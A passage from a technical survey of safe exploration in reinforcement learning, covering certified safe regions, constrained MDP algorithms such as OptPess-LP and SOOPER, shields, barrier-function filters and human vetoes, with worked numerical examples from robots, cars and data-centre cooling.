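Like Moldovan and Abbeel's return requirement, the last condition keeps the rover out of craters that it can't leave. SafeMDP looks for squares the rover may enter where a favourable measurement would certify more squares as safe. It picks the most uncertain of these and sends the rover there by the shortest safe path.

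Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the rover never breaks the limit. After a finite number of measurements, SafeMDP also certifies all the territory that any algorithm could safely reach from the same start, up to a chosen accuracy. They compared SafeMDP with versions that lack one of its parts, on a 120 by 70 metre area with a hill and a crater.

| Method | Result within 525 iterations |
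|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area, with no unsafe action |
| No search for squares that expand the region | Safe, but explored only a small part of the area |
| No return condition | Soon got stuck without a safe path to its next target |
| No slope limit | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action |
| Random actions | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

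The test supports the need for both the slope limit and the return condition, but it doesn't test the theorem's guarantee. The theorem requires

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta),$$

where $B$ bounds how irregular the terrain is and $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ measurements can reveal about it. For 525 measurements and $\delta = 0.05$, even a $\gamma_t$ of 1 would make the error bars 488 standard deviations wide on each side. The experiment used 1.4 standard deviations. At that width, a slope that only just passes has about an 8 per cent chance of exceeding the 25-degree limit, according to the model itself. Turchetta and colleagues say that this choice aims at safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run. They also had to tune the model's settings to get both safety and useful exploration.

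### When the effects of actions are unknown

The effect of a car's or drone's next action can't be predicted exactly, so the model needs error bars on the dynamics too. Berkenkamp and colleagues added these in 2017 in *Safe model-based reinforcement learning with stability guarantees*. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the method certifies safety with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step, like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If the function falls under every plausible model throughout the region where its value is below some level, the system can't leave that region. The learner collects data inside the region, improves its model and policy, and enlarges the region.

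*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) points out that this method relies on resetting the system at every time step and dividing the state space into a grid. With 100 points per dimension, a system with four state variables needs 100 million grid points, and one with six needs a trillion.

### The price of zero violation

For finite constrained MDPs, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, proved that a learner can keep every policy within its cost budget during training if it knows a strictly safe policy. This is a policy whose expected cost $c^0$ is below the budget $d$. The learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs of the environment. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, works as follows:

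1. It estimates rewards optimistically and costs pessimistically, with error bars that shrink as it gathers data.
2. It follows the known safe policy until that policy's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between $c^0$ and $d$.
3. From then on, it uses linear programming to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, no policy exceeds the budget. Leaving out constants, logarithms and terms that don't grow with the number of episodes $K$, the regret is at most

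$$\frac{H^3}{d - c^0}\sqrt{|S|^3|A|K}$$

for episodes of $H$ steps with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. An earlier algorithm, which let its total excess cost grow with $\sqrt{K}$, had a regret bound smaller by a factor of $H/(d-c^0)$. For the delivery robot, with one step per trip and a slow route that never causes a crash, this factor is $1/0.005 = 200$. Since average regret falls with the square root of the number of trips, the bound needs 40,000 times as many trips to guarantee the same average.

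The error bars in the proof are also much wider than those in the robot's table. For a run of 100 million trips and a 95 per cent guarantee, OptPess-LP would make the robot take about 16 million slow trips before first trying the fast route, which would take more than 400 years at 100 trips a day. The theorem proves that an algorithm can learn with zero violation, but OptPess-LP has no practical use for a budget this small.

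If the learner knows only the cost of a strictly safe policy, and not the policy itself, Liu and colleagues prove the weaker result that total excess cost stays below a bound that doesn't grow with the number of episodes. However, episodes below the budget offset episodes above it in this total, so individual policies can still exceed the budget.

### A barrier inside the budget

OptPess-LP stores an estimate for every state and action, so it doesn't suit a neural network with continuous states. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, use a policy gradient method with no model of the environment. It keeps the policy inside the budget by maximising

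$$J_r(\pi) + \eta \ln\big(d - J_c(\pi)\big).$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the remaining margin $d - J_c(\pi)$ approaches zero, so the learner incurs a growing penalty before it reaches the limit. Methods of this kind are called interior-point methods.

If the delivery robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, it maximises $6 + 3.8p + \eta\ln(0.005 - 0.02p)$. At the maximum, the margin is $\eta/190$. With $\eta = 0.19$, the robot takes the fast route on 20 per cent of trips and keeps a margin of 0.001. With $\eta = 0.019$, the share is 24.5 per cent and the margin is 0.0001. In both cases, $\eta$ divided by the margin is 190, the correct Lagrange multiplier. An ordinary Lagrangian learner reaches this value by exceeding the budget.

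A large step could still jump across the barrier, so the learner must limit its step size, which requires an accurate estimate of the margin. Estimating a margin of 0.001 with a standard error of half its size takes about 16,000 trips. For a margin of 0.0001, it takes about two million.

Because of this need for precision, the method needs many samples. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy in the sequence stays within the budget. The last one is within about $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, apart from an error due to the limits of the policy class. The number of samples grows as $\varepsilon^{-6}$, ignoring logarithms, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes 64 times as many. For a comparable method that keeps only the average policy within budget, the factor is 16. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning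 from Human Feedback* that the guarantee covers only the successive policies. It does not cover the altered policies that some algorithms also run to estimate gradients.

### SOOPER

Wendl and colleagues designed their algorithm, SOOPER, for robots with continuous states, unknown dynamics and a cautious initial policy. This prior policy can come from a simulator or recorded data. The learner trains a second, less cautious policy and switches to the prior policy as a backup whenever the next action looks too risky.

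To judge an action, SOOPER estimates what would happen if the robot took it once and followed the prior policy $\hat\pi$ from then on:

$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty about the next state, and $\lambda$ converts it into extra cost. With a large enough $\lambda$, this estimate is at least as high as the prior policy's cost under the worst plausible model. It is also much easier to compute, because the learner doesn't have to search for that model.

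At step $t$, the robot takes the learner's action only if

$$\text{cost so far} + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

Suppose the budget is 1 and a car has used 0.4 of it. The model predicts a further cost of 0.3 for the proposed action followed by the prior policy, and the uncertainty adds 0.2. The total is 0.9, so the car takes the action. If the uncertainty added 0.4, the total would be 1.1, and the prior policy would take over. Whenever the check allows an action, the car can switch to the prior policy afterwards and stay within the budget in expectation.

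The learner plans its ambitious policy in simulated runs of the learned model, where violations do no harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the check would hand over control, and the learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from that point. If the prior policy would earn 40 from there and a bolder but still permitted path would earn 60, the learner earns more by taking the permitted path than by triggering the handover. The budget thus becomes a rule for ending runs, and any standard reinforcement learning method can solve the resulting problem.

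Planning for reward alone might leave the robot with a mediocre policy, because the best policy may initially lie outside the set that the model can certify as safe. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states and actions. ActSafe, which As and colleagues published in 2025, instead ignores reward while it first explores, then pursues it. Wendl and colleagues object that such a learner may perform arbitrarily badly during the first phase.

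SAILR, from Wagener and colleagues (2021), also ends runs when the backup policy intervenes, but the reward at that point is a tunable setting. According to Wendl and colleagues, its guarantee also depends on interventions becoming rare, and the SAILR paper does not state conditions under which they do.

SOOPER comes with two theorems. The first states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost is within the budget in every episode. The second bounds the cumulative regret over $N$ episodes by a constant times

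$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much the data can reveal about the dynamics. The proof splits the regret into the loss from imperfect planning and the loss from handing over control too early. Both shrink as the model improves, since the check then blocks fewer harmless actions. Because $\Gamma$ itself grows with the data, average regret falls to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than about $N^{1/7}$. This holds for very smooth dynamics but not for every kind.

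### Simulated tasks and a race car

Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies under altered dynamics, then let each method continue learning under the true ones. In five simulated tasks, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training and improved on the prior policy at least as much as any competitor that also stayed within the budget. The competitors were SAILR and two constrained learning methods without safety guarantees during training. SOOPER also stayed within the budget when balancing a pole from camera images and when starting from a policy trained on two million recorded steps of a navigation task.

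The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller acted 60 times a second, with delays in steering and position measurements. Its prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. After training on the real car, SOOPER earned about twice the prior policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout.

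Those results are averages over five training runs. Even if all five stayed within their budgets, the failure rate for such runs could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The experiment is good evidence that a physical robot can learn this way, but five runs are too few to show that the probability of failure is small.

### What the guarantee assumes

SOOPER's theorems assume that from every state, not just the start line, the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best constrained policy. The ambitious policy may drive the car towards a tyre at a higher speed than the prior policy ever reached, and the prior policy must then be able to recover. Testing the prior policy only on its own cautious runs gives a designer no evidence that it can recover from such states.

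The error bars must also contain the true dynamics. The theory derives them from smoothness assumptions, while the experiments use the disagreement among several neural networks. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in their tasks. Still, networks trained on the same dry-road data may all make the same wrong prediction about ice, which would make the estimated uncertainty there too low.

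Every episode begins with a reset to a new starting state. Someone can carry a model car back to the start, but it may not be possible to reset a chemical reactor or a satellite. Wendl and colleagues name learning from a single run without resets as an open problem.

Finally, the budget limits expected cost, so a policy that meets it can still hit a tyre. An overlapping team later ran an experiment with such a car and defined the cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions. A budget on this cost allows a few gentle collisions or a rare hard one. Wendl and colleagues also leave constraints on particular states to future work.

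### Sampled models and cheaper estimates

The later experiment comes from Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that methods like SOOPER are often too cautious and need careful tuning of the exploration bonus. Their algorithm, SBSRL, randomly samples several plausible models and requires the policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget in each. It replaces the bonus with a constraint that each run must visit enough uncertain states. The constraint has no effect if the policy with the highest predicted reward already visits enough of them. Learning stops once no safe policy can meet the constraint.

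The safety proof needs at least one sampled model to be close to the truth. With $n$ state variables, the required number of samples is about

$$\ln(1/\delta)\; e^{\,n(B^2/2 + \phi)},$$

where $B$ bounds how far the true dynamics depart from the initial model and $\phi$ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With $n=4$, $B=2$, $\phi=3$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 1.5 billion models. Vignola and colleagues call the bound conservative and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

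In two simulated swing-up tasks, SBSRL came close to the best possible reward and stayed within its budget in every episode. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the budget in both tasks. Over three training runs on the race car, SBSRL improved on its prior policy and stayed safe, while a version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs.

The theory guarantees a nearly optimal policy only among those the learner can reach gradually through other safe policies. A bicycle, for example, is safe on its stand and at full speed but may fall over at walking pace, so a learner that must stay safe throughout might never find out how to ride it.

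Other work reduces computation time. Updating a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, whose update time does not grow with the amount of data. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, assumes known transitions on a finite map, as SafeMDP does.

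Murali and colleagues report that the method finished exploring Martian terrain in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while a Gaussian-process method called SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. They also report that it certified 1,979 safe states, nearly three times as many as SNO-MDP. However, they describe the map as a 40-by-40 grid, which has only 1,600 squares, a sixth of them unsafe, so the 1,979 states can't all be different squares of this map. The speed advantage is more credible because it follows from the design. The tradeoff is that the method needs more measurements to expand its safe region.

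### Guessing how smooth the world is

Nearly all of these methods need a limit on how quickly a quantity can change, and the engineer usually has to guess it. The simplest such limit is the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest possible change in the quantity per unit of distance. Suppose the delivery robot needs a tyre grip of at least 0.3 and has measured 0.5 at the edge of its known area. If grip changes by at most 0.02 per metre, the next 10 metres are safe. If the engineer assumes 0.02 but the true constant is 0.05, grip could reach the limit after 4 metres and be zero after 10, so the robot could drive onto ice that the method had certified as safe.

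A cautious engineer can choose a larger constant, but doubling it halves the distance that the robot can certify as safe from the same measurement. If the robot then hardly moves, the engineer is under pressure to lower the constant until exploration looks useful.

Murali and colleagues used the same Lipschitz constant, 0.08, for a randomly generated grid and for Mars. They also had to change SNO-MDP's published settings to reproduce its results. They argue that a Lipschitz constant is easier to estimate from data than the more abstract bound $B$ that Gaussian-process methods use. But the constant must also hold outside the safe region, where changes may be sharper than any in the data collected inside it.

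Yang and colleagues prove that some continuity assumption is necessary, so a better algorithm can't remove this problem. The engineer needs evidence for the constant from a source other than the learner's own safe data. In a tank of liquid, the heater's maximum power and the heat capacity of the contents limit how much one action can change the temperature. Road grip can change within a few centimetres where a patch of ice begins, so no constant small enough to be useful would be safe.

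## Overriding the learner: shields, barrier functions and human supervisors

When engineers know a machine's physical limits, such as how hard it can brake or how much heat it can produce, the learner doesn't have to discover them. A separate component can use this knowledge to check each action the learner proposes and block or replace unsafe ones before they take effect. Researchers call this component a shield or a safety filter. The learner can be any algorithm, even one that explores at random, because its unsafe proposals never reach the machine.

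*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) names three main tools for certifying that a controller is safe: sets of states that the system can always stay inside, barrier functions, and backup policies. All three have to account for harm that often becomes unavoidable before it happens. A car 10 metres from a wall at 20 m/s hasn't crashed yet, but no ordinary brake will stop it in time. A safety check therefore has to keep the system inside the safe set, the states from which some policy can keep it safe from then on.

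### A game against a water tank

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues showed how to compute a shield from a written rule and a rough model. Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and out at 0 to 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The learner's task is to save energy, but nobody knows in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

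The construction has four steps:

1. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". Software translates the rule into an automaton, which follows events second by second and enters an error state as soon as they break the rule. The tank's automaton keeps track of how long ago the valve last switched.
2. The designer writes an abstraction, a coarse model of everything the tank might do. It contains the ranges of the flows, but no probabilities and nothing about heating.
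3. Software combines the two into a game. In each round the environment picks any water level that the abstraction permits, and the controller then picks a valve setting. The controller loses if the automaton enters its error state.
4. Software solves the game for its winning region, the states from which the controller can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in this region.

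The winning region is the safe set under the worst case that the abstraction allows. To find it, the solver removes every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which the environment can force the game into a removed state. It repeats the second step until there are no more states to remove.

The tank's game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if no water flows out, so a tank at 93 litres reaches 99 at most. Closing the valve is safe only at 4 litres or more, because three seconds of outflow can lower the level from 4 litres to 1.

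Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rule holds at all times if the abstraction is correct. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then break the rule. A vaguer abstraction is easier to write but makes the shield block more actions. If the designer knew only that the inflow is at most 5 litres per second, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve when the tank holds more than 84 litres.

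An abstraction that rules out behaviour that can actually occur is worse. If a faulty valve lets in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres can take the level to 102. In the game, any behaviour outside the abstraction counts as a win for the controller, whatever it does next. A shield that follows this solution literally would therefore allow every action from then on, even though the tank is more dangerous than expected. The designer needs a separate alarm and a fallback for when the plant stops matching the model.

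The experiments covered two grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari submarine game and the tank. The shielded learners kept to their safety rules and in most cases learned faster than unshielded ones. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Computing the shields for the grids, the car and the tank took two seconds or less. However, the grid worlds used exact abstractions, so they provide little evidence of how a shield performs with a wrong one.

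### Shields with a budget for risk

The game treats every possible outcome, however improbable, as a move the environment can make. A shield of this kind would never let the delivery robot take the fast route, where 2 per cent of trips end in a crash. If every route carried some risk, the winning region would be empty.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead put a cap $p$ on the probability that a run ever reaches an unsafe state. They first compute $\beta(s)$, the probability of ending up in an unsafe state from $s$ under the most cautious policy. They then add a safety level $q$ to the state, which is the probability of failure that the learner may still use up. It starts at $p$. Along with each action $a$, the learner chooses a level $q(s')$ for every possible next state, subject to

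$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,q(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s').$$

Unsafe states have $\beta = 1$, so their level is always 1. If the delivery robot starts with a cap of 5 per cent, a fast trip uses 0.02 of it. After a safe arrival, the level is $(0.05 - 0.02)/0.98 = 0.0306$, and after a second one it is 0.0108. That is too low for the robot to take the fast route again with certainty, but it can take it with a probability of 54 per cent and use only the slow route afterwards. The total probability of a crash is then exactly 5 per cent.

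The guarantee holds for every policy the learner can follow in the enlarged problem, so it covers training as well as deployment. If $\beta$ is exact, the best policy in the enlarged problem is also the best of all policies that stay within the cap. In practice, a planner approximates $\beta$, and the approximation must not underestimate the danger. Ordinary value iteration, starting from zero for the safe states, approaches the true danger from below, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant that also gives an upper bound.

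They tested the shield on six simulated tasks, from small grids to a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states, with caps between 0.1 and 5 per cent. PPO behind the shield stayed within the cap throughout training and earned more reward than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in every task. Shielded PPO learned much more slowly than unshielded PPO only in the two tasks with a lake of lava, where unshielded PPO took the direct, dangerous path.

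The comparison with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian is uneven because only the shield received the relevant transition probabilities in advance. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call this assumption strong, though it is common in work on shields. The model can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the coins in Pac-Man. The cap also applies to each run separately, so with a cap of 1 per cent, a thousand training runs could include about ten failures without breaking the guarantee.

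### Braking distance as a barrier

Solving a game requires a finite number of states, so for a car's speed and position engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function $h(s)$ that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, require every action to satisfy

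$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t),$$

where $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. The margin can shrink by at most a share $\eta$ in each step, so it never falls below zero if it starts above it. A small $\eta$ makes the filter act early and gently. With $\eta = 1$, the filter acts only when the next state would be outside the safe set.

A car that brakes at $b$ m/s² needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop from speed $v$. At 20 m/s and 8 m/s², this is 25 metres. If $d$ is the distance to an obstacle, a suitable barrier function is

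$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The distance alone would not be a valid barrier, because the car could be inside the supposed safe set and still be unable to stop. The table shows the least braking the filter allows at 20 m/s, with ten checks per second and $\eta = 0.1$.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin $h$ | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 20 m | none |
| 40 m | 15 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 35 m | 10 m | 4.0 m/s² |
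| 30 m | 5 m | 6.0 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | 8.0 m/s² |

At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the allowed action closest to the learner's proposal $a_L$:

$$\min_a\; (a - a_L)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t), \quad a_{\min} \le a \le a_{\max}.$$

If the learner proposes a constant speed at 35 metres, the filter brakes at 4 m/s². If the learner proposes braking at 5 m/s², the filter changes nothing.

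Suppose rain halves the available braking to 4 m/s², so the car needs 50 metres to stop. A shield that uses the dry figure and brakes at the last moment starts braking at 25 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at 14 m/s. The filter in the table starts braking at 45 metres, but even with full braking from there, the car would hit the obstacle at 6 m/s. In both cases the check works as designed but uses the wrong safe set.

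The designer could assume wet-road braking at all times. A driver who can see only 25 metres ahead would then have to keep below 14 m/s on a dry road, where 20 m/s would be safe. On ice, with braking of 1 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s would take 200 metres.

### Learning the model that the filter uses

Cheng and colleagues reduce this problem by learning the difference between a crude model and the real system with a Gaussian process. The filter applies the barrier inequality to the worst next state within the model's error bars. When no available action satisfies the inequality, the filter chooses the one that violates it least. If the violation is never more than $\varepsilon$ per step, the system can go as far as $\varepsilon/\eta$ beyond the edge of the safe set. With $\eta = 0.1$, a violation of half a metre per step can add up to 5 metres, which is harmless on an empty road but could mean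 hitting a nearby wall.

They tested the filter with two learning algorithms. The first task was to balance a simulated pendulum within 1 radian of upright, using a model that overstated both its mass and its length by 40 per cent. In the second, the learner drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to save fuel while keeping at least 2 metres from its neighbours. Neither learner left the safe region in any trial with the filter, but almost all of the driving trials without it included collisions, even late in training.

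Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$, and give error bars of two standard deviations as an example of 95 per cent confidence. The 95 per cent applies to each prediction separately, not to a whole run. The method also needs a valid safe set to begin with, which they acknowledge is hard to compute.

A further difficulty for a car is that it measures grip mainly by braking. If it has driven gently since the rain began, its first emergency stop may also be its first good measurement. A drone can measure the wind throughout its flight, because the wind pushes on it all the time. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) flew a real drone through a canyon under unknown disturbances. Their filter learned the disturbances during the flight and computed the set of states the drone could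 reach under them. They report that this allowed less restrictive training without compromising safety.

### Correcting one step at a time

A filter can also do without a hand-written model. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, start with a measured safety signal $c$, such as a temperature, that must stay below a limit $C$. A small neural network learns how sensitive the signal is to each part of the action, which gives the prediction

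$$c(s_{t+1}) \approx c(s_t) + g(s_t)^\top a.$$

Since the prediction is linear in the action, the nearest safe action has a formula. If $a_L$ is the proposed action and only one limit is at risk, then

$$a^* = a_L - \lambda g, \qquad \lambda = \max\Big\{0,\; \frac{c + g^\top a_L - C}{g^\top g}\Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier for a single step. Suppose a cooling system is at 24.6 °C with a limit of 25 °C, and that raising the fan speed by one unit lowers the temperature by 0.3 degrees, while raising the water flow by one unit lowers it by 0.1. The learner proposes cutting the fan speed by 2 units and the water flow by 1, which would take the temperature to 25.3 °C. The multiplier is $0.3/(0.3^2 + 0.1^2) = 3$, and the corrected action cuts the fan speed by 1.1 units and the flow by 0.7, which brings the predicted temperature to exactly 25 °C.

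In four simulated tasks, with ten training runs each, learners with this safety layer never violated a limit. Dalal and colleagues compared this with penalising the learner for coming near the boundary, using six widths for the penalty zone, and a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation at every width. In the two spaceship tasks, only the learner with the safety layer converged, because the others kept hitting the walls before ever reaching the target.

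The count of zero violations doesn't cover the collection of data used to train the safety layer. That data came from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each ending at the time limit or the first constraint violation. In a working plant, such data would have to come from old records or from trials with a fallback controller ready to take over. A more accurate model didn't always make a better safety layer. Training on episodes that repeated a single random action gave lower prediction errors but worse corrections than training on episodes with a new random action at each step.

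Looking one step ahead works in these tasks because each has a margin before the boundary large enough to absorb the object's momentum. A car at 20 m/s would need a margin of at least 25 metres. A predictive safety filter replaces the fixed margin with a plan. *Including a safety procedure in RL to avoid physical agent problems* describes such a filter, which uses a data-driven model and accounts for the model's uncertainty. In the braking example, the filter would accept an action only if it still left a plan for stopping in time. This resembles SOOPER's switch to a backup policy, except that the filter keeps updating its plan instead of relying on a fixed policy.

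### Building safety into the choice of actions

Designers can also make every available action safe, so that the filter has nothing to correct. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) gives the learner a fixed list of stabilising controllers, each certified in advance to keep the quadcopter inside the same safe set. The learner only decides which one to use, so every policy it tries is safe, but it can only find manoeuvres that at least one of the listed controllers would make.

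AIhub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) describes ATACOM, which restricts the directions in which a robot can move. ATACOM treats the robot's constraints as a surface, like that of a sphere, and lets the robot move only along it. On two simulated robots that played air hockey, it kept violations low but did not eliminate them, because a digital controller moves in short straight steps that leave the surface slightly.

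ATACOM also doesn't guarantee long-term safety when other agents are involved. In AIhub's example, an animal that avoids each predator at every step can still end up surrounded by a group of them. No step breaks a constraint until the animal has no safe move left. A shield that solves the whole game would detect the trap in advance, but it needs a model of how the predators move.

*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) adds a barrier filter to trained policies to limit joint positions, speeds, torques and collisions. In tests on real hardware, the filter eliminated violations on a robot arm with seven joints and reduced them on a humanoid robot. The humanoid's policy, trained with a safe reinforcement learning method, had 10.04 violations per second without the filter and 0.80 with it, a reduction of 92 per cent. That still leaves 48 violations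 per minute, and the rate doesn't show how serious they were.

### What the learner stores after a correction

A filter can keep a machine safe without improving the policy that controls it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that filters don't directly solve the problem of optimising a policy under constraints. What the policy learns depends partly on how the designer records a blocked action.

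Suppose a strict shield replaces every fast trip the delivery robot proposes with a slow one, which earns a reward of 6. The robot uses Q-learning, and no trip affects a later one. The table shows three ways to record the replacement.

| What the learner stores | Resulting estimates | Policy without the shield |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed action with the reward it received | Fast 6, slow 6 | Takes either route |
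| The executed action only | Slow 6, fast stays at its starting value | Depends on the starting value |
| The proposed action with a penalty | Slow 6, fast negative | Takes the slow route |

With the first method, the learner can keep proposing fast trips indefinitely, because the shield turns each into a slow one. This does no harm until someone removes the shield. With the second, a learner that starts with a high estimate for the fast route will propose it every time and never find out that this is pointless. The penalty gives the safest policy in this example, but only because the robot has a single choice to learn. In a larger problem, there are always unsafe actions that the learner has never proposed and so has never been penalised for.

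Alshiekh and colleagues describe the first and third methods and conclude that both require the shield to stay on after training. Penalties can also make the final policy worse. In one of their grid worlds, the only learner to find the shortest path was trained without penalties. At each step, it submitted a ranked list of three actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. A shield can instead give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. The learner then never tries the blocked actions, so it also needs the shield after training.

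For policy gradient methods, storing the proposed action effectively makes the shield part of the environment. The learner then correctly estimates how good its proposals are after the shield has corrected them, but it can't learn to prefer one proposal over another if both lead to the same correction. At 35 metres from the obstacle, for example, accelerating, holding the speed and braking slightly all end in braking at 4 m/s². If the designer stores the executed action instead, the basic update is biased, because it is only valid for actions chosen by the policy itself.

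To let the learner build on the safe behaviour that took place, Cheng and colleagues train a second neural network to reproduce the filter's past corrections and add its output to the learner's proposals. In the pendulum task, the first policy was so poor that the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the safe region. By the end of training, the filter made no corrections in the runs they show. This is a good sign, but only for the states the pendulum visited with the filter active. A hard push could take it to a state where the policy has never controlled it alone.

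The shield also affects whether learning converges. If it keeps its own record, such as the time since the valve last switched, the learner's state must include that record, or the problem loses the Markov property. The convergence argument also requires the shield to choose replacement actions in the same way throughout training. A filter that updates its model during training doesn't meet this condition, because each update changes the learner's environment.

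### A person with a veto

People can recognise many dangers that nobody has written down as a rule. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a learner play Atari games and block catastrophic actions. They trained a classifier on the person's decisions to take over the blocking after about four hours. When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, this prevented all of them without slowing the learner down. A learner that was penalised but never blocked kept causing catastrophes, because its neural network lost what it had learned about them once they became rare in its recent experience. In Road Runner, where there are more varied ways to die, the classifier made deaths much rarer but didn't eliminate them.

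Saunders and colleagues conclude that their version of human blocking would need an infeasible amount of human labour in more complex environments. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a classifier needs 1,000 examples of dangerous proposals, and a robot proposes something dangerous once every 10,000 decisions. The supervisor has to watch 10 million decisions, which takes 278 hours at ten decisions per second. If dangerous proposals are a hundred times rarer, collecting the examples takes 27,800 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. Human blocking therefore takes far less labour with a reckless learner than in settings where a disaster is rare but serious.

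*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a variant by Hilleli and El-Yaniv. Their classifier recognises unsafe states and hands control to a policy trained on human demonstrations, and the learner also trains on what that policy does. A person then doesn't have to supply each correction, but the classifier can still miss dangers absent from its training data.

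In a car, the supervisor can take the wheel. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, taught a real car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road, using images from a single camera. The car earned reward for driving forward, and the episode ended whenever the safety driver took over. The takeover therefore prevented an accident and also signalled a mistake to the learner.

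Using takeovers in this way makes the driver's habits part of the task. A nervous driver ends episodes early and teaches the car to keep well away from the edge of the road, while a relaxed one teaches it that small margins are fine. The driver also has to react in time. At 20 m/s, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds adds 30 metres to the stopping distance, bringing it to 55 metres on the dry road and 80 metres on the wet road. Human takeover is therefore much safer at low speed on a quiet road than in fast traffic.

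Newer systems differ in how they use a human takeover and the correction that follows. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several of them. RLIF gives a negative reward when a takeover begins, so the person's correction doesn't have to be nearly optimal. HIL-SERL stores corrections with both the human demonstrations and the robot's own experience. Both systems still need an operator to watch all the time. *UniIntervene++* instead trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to hand control back, and keeps the person as a last safeguard.

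### Cooling buildings under operators' limits

Cooling suits learning on a live system unusually well. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017) explains that data-centre operators can generally set the fans and water flow very high, which is expensive but keeps the cold air within its temperature limit. If the air gets too warm for a routine reason, the same setting eventually cools it. A learner can therefore make small mistakes, provided that something switches to this setting in time. Dalal and colleagues point out that each switch wastes energy, so a safety layer that avoids switching also saves money.

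*Safety-first AI for Autonomous Data Centre Cooling and Industrial Control* (2018) describes a Google and DeepMind system that directly controlled the cooling of several Google data centres. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose those that would use the least energy within the safety constraints. The local control system then checked each instruction against limits the operators had set. Operators could also switch back to the earlier rule-based system at any time. Google and DeepMind reported energy savings of about 12 per cent at launch and about 30 per cent after nine months, as the system collected more data.

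Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, applied the approach at two commercial facilities that Google didn't run. They report energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent. Their controller predicted the energy use and the constrained measurements for each candidate action, and discarded any action whose predicted measurements broke a limit.

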